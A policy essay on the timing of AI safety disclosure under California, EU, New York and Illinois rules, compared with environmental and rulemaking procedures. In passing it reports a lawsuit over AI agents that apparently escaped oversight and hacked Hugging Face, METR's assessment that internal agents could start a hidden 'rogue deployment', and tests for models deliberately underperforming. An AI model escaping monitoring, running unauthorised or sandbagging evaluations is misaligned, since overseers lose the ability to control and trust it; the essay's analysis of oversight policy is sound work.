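California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, California's general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The reported claims do not include one for penalties under SB 53. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue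 hacking incident*, put those penalties at $2,500 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue.

SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" may partly explain the choice of law. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody would usually have to fit the fourth category to count. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Individual reports are confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals each year.

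The lawsuit still bears on publication because part of it concerns what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring people that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". Bonta's office also told the Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI responded that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory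 has found. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they succeed, a developer could be liable for an inaccurate public account of its testing even where SB 53 required no account.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than SB 53, and regulators receive more detail under its code of practice, but the public may get less. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission can therefore learn of a model during training, which is earlier than under any of the American state laws. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, but only the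 Commission receives the notifications.

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The only document the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish is a summary of the content used to train it. This summary helps copyright holders, but it doesn't explain why a company judged a model safe.

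The reasoning appears in a different document, the Model Report, which comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission published the code in July 2025. It is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

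A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. In the report, the company must justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders contributed. For Heron, the report would have to cover why the committee accepted the patched filter and what discovery would change the committee's mind. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results, which could omit all of this.

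The AI Office gets little more time to react than the Californian public does, because a company can submit its report on the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it submits an interim report with the main reasons on time. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model.

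The code requires companies to publish a summary of the framework or the Model Report only if, and only to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It sets no separate date for publishing the summary. A company can skip the summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The public version may omit sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them.

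The potential fines are much larger than California's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a company that never signed the code can still be fined and has to demonstrate its compliance another way.

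### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

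The amended act uses the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations and covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Large developers again have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a framework. The report on a new model is due by the time the model is released, and the grounds for redaction are similar to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the two laws as close in many respects, with a few important differences.

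New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must also file disclosure statements with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules, so the state could make its requirements more detailed without passing another statute. The department also has broad powers to enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The state's attorney general can enforce it too, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

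Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also borrows heavily from California. Large developers must publish a framework and a report on each new model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must report critical incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The risk summaries in the public reports must be machine-readable, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says neither of the other state laws requires. This should make it easier to compare companies or track one company's results over time.

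Summaries of SB 315 differ on when transparency reports are due. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a bill-tracking page, says before deployment, while MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* says before or at the time of deployment. The second reading better fits the California law that SB 315 is modeled on. Even under the first, a developer could publish immediately before deployment, because "before" sets no minimum interval.

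The main new requirement is an annual independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to a summary of the act by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework and, according to DLA Piper (2026), assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. An auditor could therefore find that Heron had a safety committee but ignored it. Carahsoft also reports that the company has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

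An annual audit can cover decisions that a system card omits, but usually only after the launch. Redaction also limits what the audit report discloses. According to DLA Piper, the company makes the permitted redactions, on much the same grounds as in California, before sending the report to the state. The attorney general and the emergency agency therefore start with the same text as the public. The company must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. According to Carahsoft, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

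### Federal pre-emption, federal testing and the White House accord

Federal law could displace all three state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or validly overrides, it. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a second attempt, a clause proposed for the annual defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge those laws, but only an act of Congress or a court ruling can displace them.

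SB 53 remained in force in autumn 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to take effect in January. In September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI models. In California and New York, a developer can meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois also allows this for risk assessments and audits, if the federal standard covers them.

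Federal review of models before release was voluntary in the same period. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a federal testing body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine major models before and after release. Testing before release can influence a developer's decision about the launch, and officials can see material that would be dangerous to publish. But the agreements don't require a company to wait for the government's approval or to publish the findings.

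Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which did not make such review compulsory. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document describes itself as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". Ignoring it would embarrass a company but would not lead to a fine.

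The table sets out the position for large developers. The entries for New York and Illinois apply from January 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Published before release | Published at release | Confidential to government | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company's general safety framework | Transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Comment period; public account of internal use; report on a cancelled model |
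| European Union | No risk document on the particular model | Summary of training content; under the code, a risk summary only where necessary, with no separate deadline | Notification of a systemic-risk model; incident reports; under the code, the full framework and Model Report | Comment period; publication of the full Model Report |
| New York | The company's general safety framework | Transparency report similar to California's | Incident reports | Comment period; independent audit |
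| Illinois | The company's general safety framework | Transparency report with machine-readable risk summaries; audit findings follow annually from 2028 | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Comment period; audit before each release |
| US federal government | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever developers share under voluntary agreements | Government review before release; publication of test results |

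## Choosing the moment of disclosure

The American state laws and the EU's code all tie the main report on a new model to its release. A law or a company policy could instead require a report on fixed dates, when a model crosses a capability threshold, or when the company starts training a model or using it internally. The choice can move publication by months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

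An earlier report generally leaves more decisions open but contains less evidence. Each trigger for disclosure also gives a company a different way to delay or avoid the report.

| Trigger | What starts the clock | What the company can know by then | Who can still act | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Customers get access | The results of its full testing programme | Customers who have not started using the model; the company, by withdrawing it | Keep the model in-house, or present a limited launch as a test |
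| Fixed calendar | A date arrives | Whatever it has learned up to a cut-off date | Anyone with influence over decisions that happen to be open on that date | Start using or selling a model just after a report |
| Capability threshold | Staff conclude that a model has a dangerous ability | Evidence about that ability, often from early tests | Governments and others who need to prepare; anyone with influence over the release | Set the threshold high, test weakly, or leave the finding open |
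| Start of training or internal use | A training run begins, or staff get access | Forecasts from smaller models, or the first tests of the finished one | Anyone with influence over the run or over how staff use the model | Describe the use as an experiment, or change the model in many small steps |

### Public release

Requiring disclosure at release has practical advantages. Companies already test models and write system cards before a launch, so a new requirement can fit into an existing process, and outsiders can see when a model goes on sale. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that legislation use this trigger and require an updated card whenever a developer substantially revises the model.

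Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks a model's release is a poor moment for disclosure. Companies are in a hurry to launch, and staff come under heavy pressure to finish anything that could delay a launch, even if its quality suffers. Suppose a new law required Heron's card to include a section on the risk of sabotage. If the section isn't ready the day before launch, the safety team will probably drop more useful work to write something thin overnight.

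Greenblatt also thinks that most of the danger from AI comes from use inside companies, at least until AI has had large economic effects or set off an obvious military build-up. A rule about release then gives the false impression that a model is safe until customers have it. Even people who know better may start to behave as if that were true.

A rule that requires disclosure at release also leaves out models that companies keep in-house. Greenblatt thinks this would matter most if companies' internal models pulled far ahead of their public ones, for example by more than a year at the 2025 rate of progress. Delaney and colleagues give a reason such a gap might open. A model that greatly speeds up AI research would help competitors if they could buy it, so its developer may prefer to keep it. The rule would give the developer another reason to do so, because it wouldn't have to report on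 a model it didn't release.

### A fixed calendar

Greenblatt prefers that companies report every quarter, but he would also accept a report within about a month of each release. The quarterly report could cover an unreleased model if the model was appreciably more capable than the public ones and the company had used it for longer than a set period. He would let companies withhold information for perhaps a few months so that they had time to decide what to disclose and didn't have to reveal a coming product.

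METR tried something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed each company as a whole, without reference to any launch. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. This finding depends on what a company's agents can access and who monitors them, so it would fit awkwardly in a system card for one product.

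The exercise also shows how easily a company can avoid a voluntary disclosure schedule. METR let participants drop out silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. It tentatively planned the next round for late 2026, although it expected agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment to grow substantially within months.

Scheduled reporting doesn't eliminate rushed work either. In its first year, Anthropic's policy required new evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that the latest round had been three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, the techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid hurried, lower-quality tests. Greenblatt's complaint about tying disclosure to release therefore applies to his own proposal too, though probably with less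 force, since a late quarterly report doesn't delay a product.

A quarterly report has less influence over a model's release than a model card that must be published first. An unfinished card stops the launch, and a result too alarming to publish gives the company a reason to reconsider. A quarterly report may describe a model that customers have already used for 11 weeks. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety results, outsiders spent weeks not knowing whether the company had done any safety testing. Such waits could be normal under a quarterly rule.

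How much this loss of leverage matters depends on the release rule that a calendar would replace. Under the American state laws, outsiders have little leverage, and employees who can refuse to sign off the card hold most of what exists. If a law required publication a month before release, outsiders would also have leverage, and they would lose it under a calendar.

A company can tie disclosure to both a schedule and model releases. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule, but it also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly.

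### A model that arrives the day after a report

On any publication schedule, a company will sometimes start using a model before it has published anything about it. Until it publishes, outsiders have to treat evidence about an earlier model as evidence about the new one. Greenblatt accepts this if progress is slow and continuous enough and companies build a margin into their safeguards. The safeguards should be adequate for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six.

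Suppose Heron enters internal use the day after a quarterly report, with the next report about 90 days away. Suppose also that task horizons double every four months, or about 120 days. (A model's task horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.) Over the gap, horizons grow by a factor of

2^(90/120) = 2^0.75 ≈ 1.7

If a company reports every 90 days and the length of tasks its best model can manage doubles every four months, a company with a model that manages ten-hour tasks at one report will have one that manages 17-hour tasks by the next. Safeguards with a six-month margin would allow for growth of 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times, so they should still be adequate. But if task length doubled every two months, it would grow 2.8 times in 90 days, and the same safeguards would run out of margin just as the next report came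 out. The company would have to report every 45 days to bring the growth between reports back to 1.7 times. Greenblatt therefore wants more frequent reports if AI begins to speed up AI research.

The calculation gives a rough idea of how out of date a quarterly report can become, but it doesn't measure danger. A horizon 1.7 times as long may make no difference to one kind of harm and make another possible for the first time. The figure also describes a trend across successive models. Heron itself does not get 1.7 times better before its report is published, although engineers may give it new tools. Progress comes in steps. If Heron is a large step, most of the growth arrives on its first day of use, and outsiders know nothing about it for the remaining 89 days, so the condition that progress be continuous matters as much as the condition that it be slow.

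Something close to this example happened in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had published its first risk reports alongside the policy. The policy took effect on 24 February, the same day Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic. On a strictly quarterly schedule, the next report would have been due around 25 May, almost seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

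Anthropic's actual schedule allows a longer delay. Its reports can be six months apart, and each needs to cover only the models in use on a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. A model that arrived just after the cut-off could therefore go about seven months without being covered in a regular report, during which horizons in the example would grow by a factor of 3.4. Anthropic also promises separate analyses at release and after it identifies a much riskier internal model, which should shorten the delay for the models that matter most.

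### Crossing a capability threshold

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that companies tell the public as soon as they find a dangerous ability in a model. Though they had disagreed over an earlier Californian AI bill, both thought the public could not sensibly debate AI policy without knowing what companies were building. They also worried that a company could build, in near-total secrecy, a system powerful enough to change the world.

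Under one proposal, a company would tell the public when it first observed that a model had reached a novel and major capability, as measured by the company's own safety plan. It would disclose that the capability existed but could keep the method secret. The announcement could go through the government's AI Safety Institute, which would not have to name the company.

In Heron's case, the public might learn that an unnamed developer had a model that could give serious help with biological weapons. Health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA could then begin to prepare months before anyone could buy access to the model. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also argued for early notice, telling Transformer that the public should have more time to get ready. Anonymity would protect the company from some attention from thieves and competitors, though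 many people would guess its identity because there are so few frontier developers. If nobody could guess, nobody outside government could press the company to delay the release or explain itself.

The obvious objection to disclosing a first result is that it may be wrong. Heron's 63% on the pathogen questions only justified further investigation, and the biologists who investigated disagreed. More work may not settle the matter quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a randomised trial. He calls this the "grey zone". A company that waited for proof before announcing a dangerous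 capability would have stayed silent throughout that period, though announcing it in May 2025 would have risked being wrong.

This supports careful wording more than silence. A company can announce that it can't rule out a capability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, and later publish a correction or confirmation. It can also wait a little before announcing. METR compares announcing dangerous capabilities to disclosing previously unknown software flaws, which researchers don't have to publish as soon as they find them. A few weeks would often be enough to repeat a test or patch a filter, but without a deadline, a company could keep checking until the launch.

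Early tests can also miss a danger. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. But when a test does underestimate a model, a threshold rule produces no announcement, and outsiders can't distinguish that silence from a good result. A scheduled report would at least have to describe the test, so a specialist could notice what was missing.

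A company has reasons to stay below its own thresholds. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because under the old policy some findings would have forced it to pause or slow down. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments. The pressure would be weaker if crossing a threshold led only to an announcement, but announcements still draw attention from reporters and regulators. Greenblatt adds that existing thresholds are too coarse to rely on, since a model can become considerably riskier without crossing any of them.

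### The start of training or internal use

Regulators of cars and toys can reasonably focus on the period before sale, because these products mainly endanger their buyers. METR argues that powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, which can hurt the public while still in the laboratory. Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or the model itself may pursue unintended goals and sabotage the research it is helping with.

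A company can stop the harm from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or stopping its own engineers from using it. But the risk of theft remains as long as the model's files exist. By METR's reasoning, the decision to train is the hardest to undo, and outsiders who first hear about a model when it goes into internal use learn of it after that decision has been made.

Before training, though, a company can report little about the particular model beyond the planned size of the run and a forecast based on smaller models. The size is easy to verify in principle and already triggers the EU's confidential notice, but it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. METR puts more weight on rules that a company can publish well in advance, such as how it will decide whether to train a larger model and when it will disclose a dangerous ability. Readers could criticise those rules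 before the company had a result to defend.

By the start of internal use, a company has a finished or nearly finished model to test, though perhaps only briefly. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal deployment lasted 24 hours and included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming in dangerous-capability tests. METR's minimum is that companies test for dangerous capabilities before they let staff use a model widely. A report at this stage could also cover more than test results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) sorts the information that companies should provide into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company can describe its intended usage and its governance on the first day. For Heron, the report would list the tools engineers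 may connect to it, describe the monitoring, and name the person who can shut it off.

Greenblatt agrees with METR about where the danger lies but doesn't want to require a report before internal use begins. He expects this requirement would make the rush worse, since engineers want a new model even sooner than customers do. Companies would also resist describing unreleased products. The start of internal use is also hard to define, because developers try out many short-lived versions of a model and keep adding tools. A company could therefore move from an experiment to heavy reliance without ever making a single decision that looked like a deployment.

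Delaney and colleagues deal with that last problem by combining triggers. In their scheme, a company first asks whether an internal system poses more risk than anything it has released. The system might pose more risk because it is more capable, lacks the usual safety filters, or was trained in a new way that makes its goals harder to check. Fixing a bug or adding one tool would not normally count. The company then asks whether the new system undermines its existing safety case. If so, it has 14 days to send the regulator an update, as comprehensive as the change requires. An unforeseen and serious incident also calls for a new safety case. Otherwise, a report is due after three months, to catch small changes that have added up.

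Disclosure after fourteen days is late for anyone who would have opposed the rollout, but if task horizons grow at the rate assumed earlier, they lengthen by only about 8% in that time, compared with roughly 70% over a full quarter. The regulator gets the full report and the public gets a redacted summary. However, the company itself answers the questions about risk, and if it wrongly decides nothing important has changed, even the regulator has to wait for the quarterly report.

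## How governments publish drafts and evidence for comment before deciding

None of the AI laws described earlier gives the public time to respond before a developer acts. When governments make their own decisions, they often publish a draft or the evidence behind it, give the public time to comment and then explain what they decided. Courts can sometimes enforce this procedure. AI companies have no such duty to the public. They could follow most of these steps voluntarily, but some steps work only because an outsider can enforce them.

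### The Aarhus Convention and open options

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, requires governments to let the public take part in environmental decisions early, "when all options are open" (Article 6, as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, 2005). The EU and most European countries are parties to it.

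The article covers permits for projects such as refineries and nuclear power stations. The authority first tells the people concerned what the applicant has proposed, what kinds of decision are possible and where to send comments. It then gives them free access to the relevant information, including the project's significant effects, a non-technical summary and an outline of the main alternatives the applicant studied. People can submit any comment they consider relevant. The authority must take "due account" of the response and publish its decision with reasons. Anyone with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision before a court or another independent body. Recognised environmental groups count as having that interest under the treaty.

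The Aarhus Convention doesn't say how many days people should have to read the documents and comment. Its Compliance Committee, which hears complaints against governments, decides this case by case. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects its rulings. The committee found that three days with the papers before a hearing can never be enough. It found ten working days too few for a major landfill in Lithuania and for a case in Portugal with 1,776 technical files, but sixty working days reasonable for more than 6,000 pages. In a later Lithuanian case, it treated 20 working days as the minimum for an environmental impact report, half before the hearing and half after.

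OpenAI published Astra's test results two days before launch. Two days would be far too short for a consultation under this standard, though OpenAI wasn't holding one. To meet the standard, Heron's company would need to publish its draft system card about four weeks before deciding whether to launch.

An option that is legally open can be unrealistic in practice. In a case about the Mochovce nuclear power station in Slovakia, the committee considered a system in which the public could comment only after the authority had permitted construction. The authority could still legally refuse permission to operate, but the committee thought commercial and political pressure would make refusal politically unrealistic once the plant existed. In a French case, it added that a legal power to refuse is not enough if authorities hardly ever refuse comparable applications.

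On this reasoning, a comment period that began when Heron was finished would be too late to influence the decision to train it. It could still be early enough to influence the choice of filters or customers, which is far easier to change than a reactor's design.

The committee does allow governments to decide in stages. In a Czech case, it accepted an environmental review of a nuclear plant that left the exact reactor design open, provided the public could take part again when the authority considered the designs. Before training, an AI developer could similarly consult the public on the maximum size of the run and the safeguards it would have ready. After testing, it could consult on the results and the terms of release.

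An authority can also promote the option it prefers, but it must let people propose alternatives, including doing nothing, consider them, and give reasons for those it rejects. So Heron's company could announce that it hoped to launch in June, as long as it might still decide not to launch. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a developer can decide not to launch.

The convention's separation between the applicant and the authority is harder to copy. A developer asks for a permit and a public body decides. The committee has ruled that governments can't rely solely on the developer to run the consultation. It found Lithuania in breach because comments went first to an organisation that did not have to be independent of the developer. In a case about Belarus, it also ruled that the authority must receive the full comments, not just a summary.

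Heron's company is both the applicant and the authority. It could send comments straight to its board or to an outside body so that the launch team can't filter them. Even under the convention, though, commenters have no veto. "Due account" requires the authority to consider their comments seriously, and no court would check whether a private company had done so.

### Rulemaking in the United States

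American agencies write most binding regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, takes written comments, and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act sets no minimum comment period, and agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. *The Good Cause Exemption from APA Rulemaking Requirements* (1984) quotes the Act's exceptions to this process for military and foreign affairs, agency management, grants and contracts. An agency can also skip the comment period if it has good cause.

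Courts developed agencies' duty to disclose the data behind a proposed rule. The leading case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on dust from cement kilns. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit for new plants in August 1971, and in December it adopted a rule allowing 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into the kiln. More than 200 parties commented. The EPA had published a background document with its proposal but didn't disclose where or how it had carried out its one successful test on a dry-process kiln, so manufacturers could comment only on a brief summary of the results. They received the details in April 1972, four months after the EPA adopted the rule.

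One manufacturer gave the data to Ralph Striker, an engineer who had designed dust controls for cement plants. In one test that the EPA had used to show that plants could comply, it had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton, well under the limit. Striker calculated that the agency had sampled the dust inaccurately and that the correct figure was about 0.404, which was over the limit.

The court sent the matter back to the EPA to consider the criticism. The agency added Striker's analysis to the file but didn't reply to it. In 1973 the court sent the rule back again. It held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, "is known only to the agency". The court said an agency should generally disclose the basis for a proposal along with the proposal itself. If that isn't possible, the agency should release the information when it becomes available and accept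 comments then. The court didn't require the EPA to suspend the rule in the meantime.

The judges didn't require the EPA to answer every comment. A commenter had to show why an alleged mistake might have affected the result, as Striker had done. Manufacturers normally couldn't raise criticisms in court that they hadn't raised with the agency. The EPA's lawyers argued on appeal that the tests had not been the primary basis for the limit, although the agency had published statements that they were. The court ruled that lawyers can't substitute new reasons for the ones an agency gave.

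Open Casebook's *Informal Rulemaking and Informal Adjudication* reprints a 1977 case in which an appeals court refused to enforce the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) smoked-fish requirements against a whitefish processor. The FDA had wanted to apply the same heating, time and salt requirements to almost every species. A federal fisheries bureau warned that this wasn't commercially feasible and suggested different requirements for each species, but the FDA kept its general requirements for every species except chub. The court ruled against the FDA partly because the agency hadn't disclosed its scientific data or answered the claim that the requirements would make the product unsellable.

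Heron's company could follow this procedure without any change in the law. It would publish the 63% score along with the prompting method and scoring rules. If the questions were dangerous to publish, it could describe them publicly and show the full text only to vetted specialists. It would then reply to any comment that identified an error large enough to move the score below the 60% threshold or far above it. Under the court's test of significance, it would not have to answer vague complaints.

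Without a court, though, the company could treat a critic as the EPA treated Striker and file the criticism without answering it. California's SB 53 may offer a substitute. If a large developer wrote a comment period and a duty to reply into its safety framework, the state's attorney general could probably enforce them. But the company doesn't have to make these commitments, and could later withdraw them by amending the framework.

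### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, applies when a federal agency plans or approves a project with significant environmental effects, such as a new railway. The agency must write an environmental impact statement that covers the foreseeable effects, feasible alternatives and any irreversible use of resources. The Act lets the agency approve a project that its own statement describes as harmful, provided it considered the harm. Similarly, American state AI laws let a developer publish alarming test results in its safety report and launch the model anyway.

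For more than 40 years, regulations from the White House Council on Environmental Quality governed the procedure. An agency first asked the public what it should study. It then published a draft statement, allowed at least 45 days for comments and responded to them in a final statement. After that it normally had to wait at least 30 days before deciding. Until it decided, it could not take steps that would limit its choice of reasonable alternatives.

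The statements grew very long. By the council's count, final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged about 660 pages, with a median of about 450. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that campaigns against heavy regulation, gives a more extreme example. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The responsible agency, the Surface Transportation Board, held six public meetings, reviewed more than 1,900 comments and produced a 3,600-page statement.

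In 2023 Congress added page limits to NEPA. An environmental impact statement can have up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. An environmental assessment, a shorter document for projects with smaller or uncertain effects, can have up to 75. The council's regulations had recommended the 150- and 300-page figures since 1978, and the 2023 change made them law. The limits exclude citations and appendices, so the Utah railway's statement could have met the upper limit with 300 pages of main text and 3,300 pages of appendices. That would help someone who wanted the main findings, but a specialist checking the calculations might have just as much to read as before, with the important parts in the appendices.

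Congress also set deadlines of two years for a statement and one year for an assessment, with extensions only where necessary. *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations*, a comparison of the new procedures by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that several departments have told staff to meet these deadlines unless the analysis is inadequate. Under later legislation, a project's sponsor can halve the time allowed by paying 125% of the expected cost of preparing or overseeing the document.

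In May 2025, the Supreme Court addressed a suspected cause of the statements' length when it ruled on the Utah railway in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A lower court had faulted the board for limiting its study of the railway's effects. The justices held 8–0 that the board did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time and place, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains that courts must now give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers and contains.

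The court thought that aggressive judicial review had led agencies to write ever longer statements to protect themselves from lawsuits. Any enforceable duty to explain faces this problem, because officials have a reason to include everything if a court can overturn a decision over an omission. Judicial deference eases that pressure, but it also gives officials less reason to answer a good objection. In the legal commentary *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, Marotta expects more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error.

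By then the council had already withdrawn its regulations. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that the council had relied on for its power to bind other agencies, and the withdrawal took effect on 11 April. Agencies wrote their own replacement procedures. Beveridge & Diamond found that the Interior Department's procedures provided for other agencies and the applicant, but not the public, to comment on a draft statement. The Energy and Transportation Departments made public comment discretionary, except where other laws require it for certain transport projects. The Agriculture Department planned to stop publishing draft statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Administration Issues New Revised Permitting Rules*. In April 2026, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* still described publishing drafts as generally optional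 under the new procedures.

The 2023 law still requires an agency to invite comments when it announces that it will prepare a statement. At that point more options are open than when a draft comes out, so in one sense the public takes part earlier. But people have no analysis to criticise yet. They can suggest that the agency study a river, for example, but can't point out errors in its measurements of the river's flow. Striker could find the error in the cement test only because the EPA had already run the test and written down its method.

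The Interior Department has also changed its position on when the public should see a statement. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) says that the federal Freedom of Information Act governs how far an agency must make a statement public. Agencies may take this to mean that they can wait until someone requests it.

Supporters of the changes argue that opponents of development have used environmental review to delay useful infrastructure, and that each agency can design a better process for its own work. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, objected in comments to the Interior Department that public input is the core of NEPA and improves government decisions. Both can be right, since a comment period can expose a serious mistake in one project and only delay another. The new procedures let agencies decide which projects get a comment period, but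 an agency that has made a mistake may not realise that it needs outside criticism.

The Council on Environmental Quality issued the repeal of its regulations before taking comments on it. According to *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the council published the repeal as an "interim final rule" on 25 February 2025, accepted comments until 27 March and let the rule take effect 15 days later. It received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and adopted the repeal in January 2026 without changes. One commenter complained that the timetable made commenting meaningless. The council replied that the law had not required it to take comments at all. It had also concluded that it probably had no power to issue binding regulations without the 1977 executive order, so even a persuasive case for keeping them would not have changed its decision.

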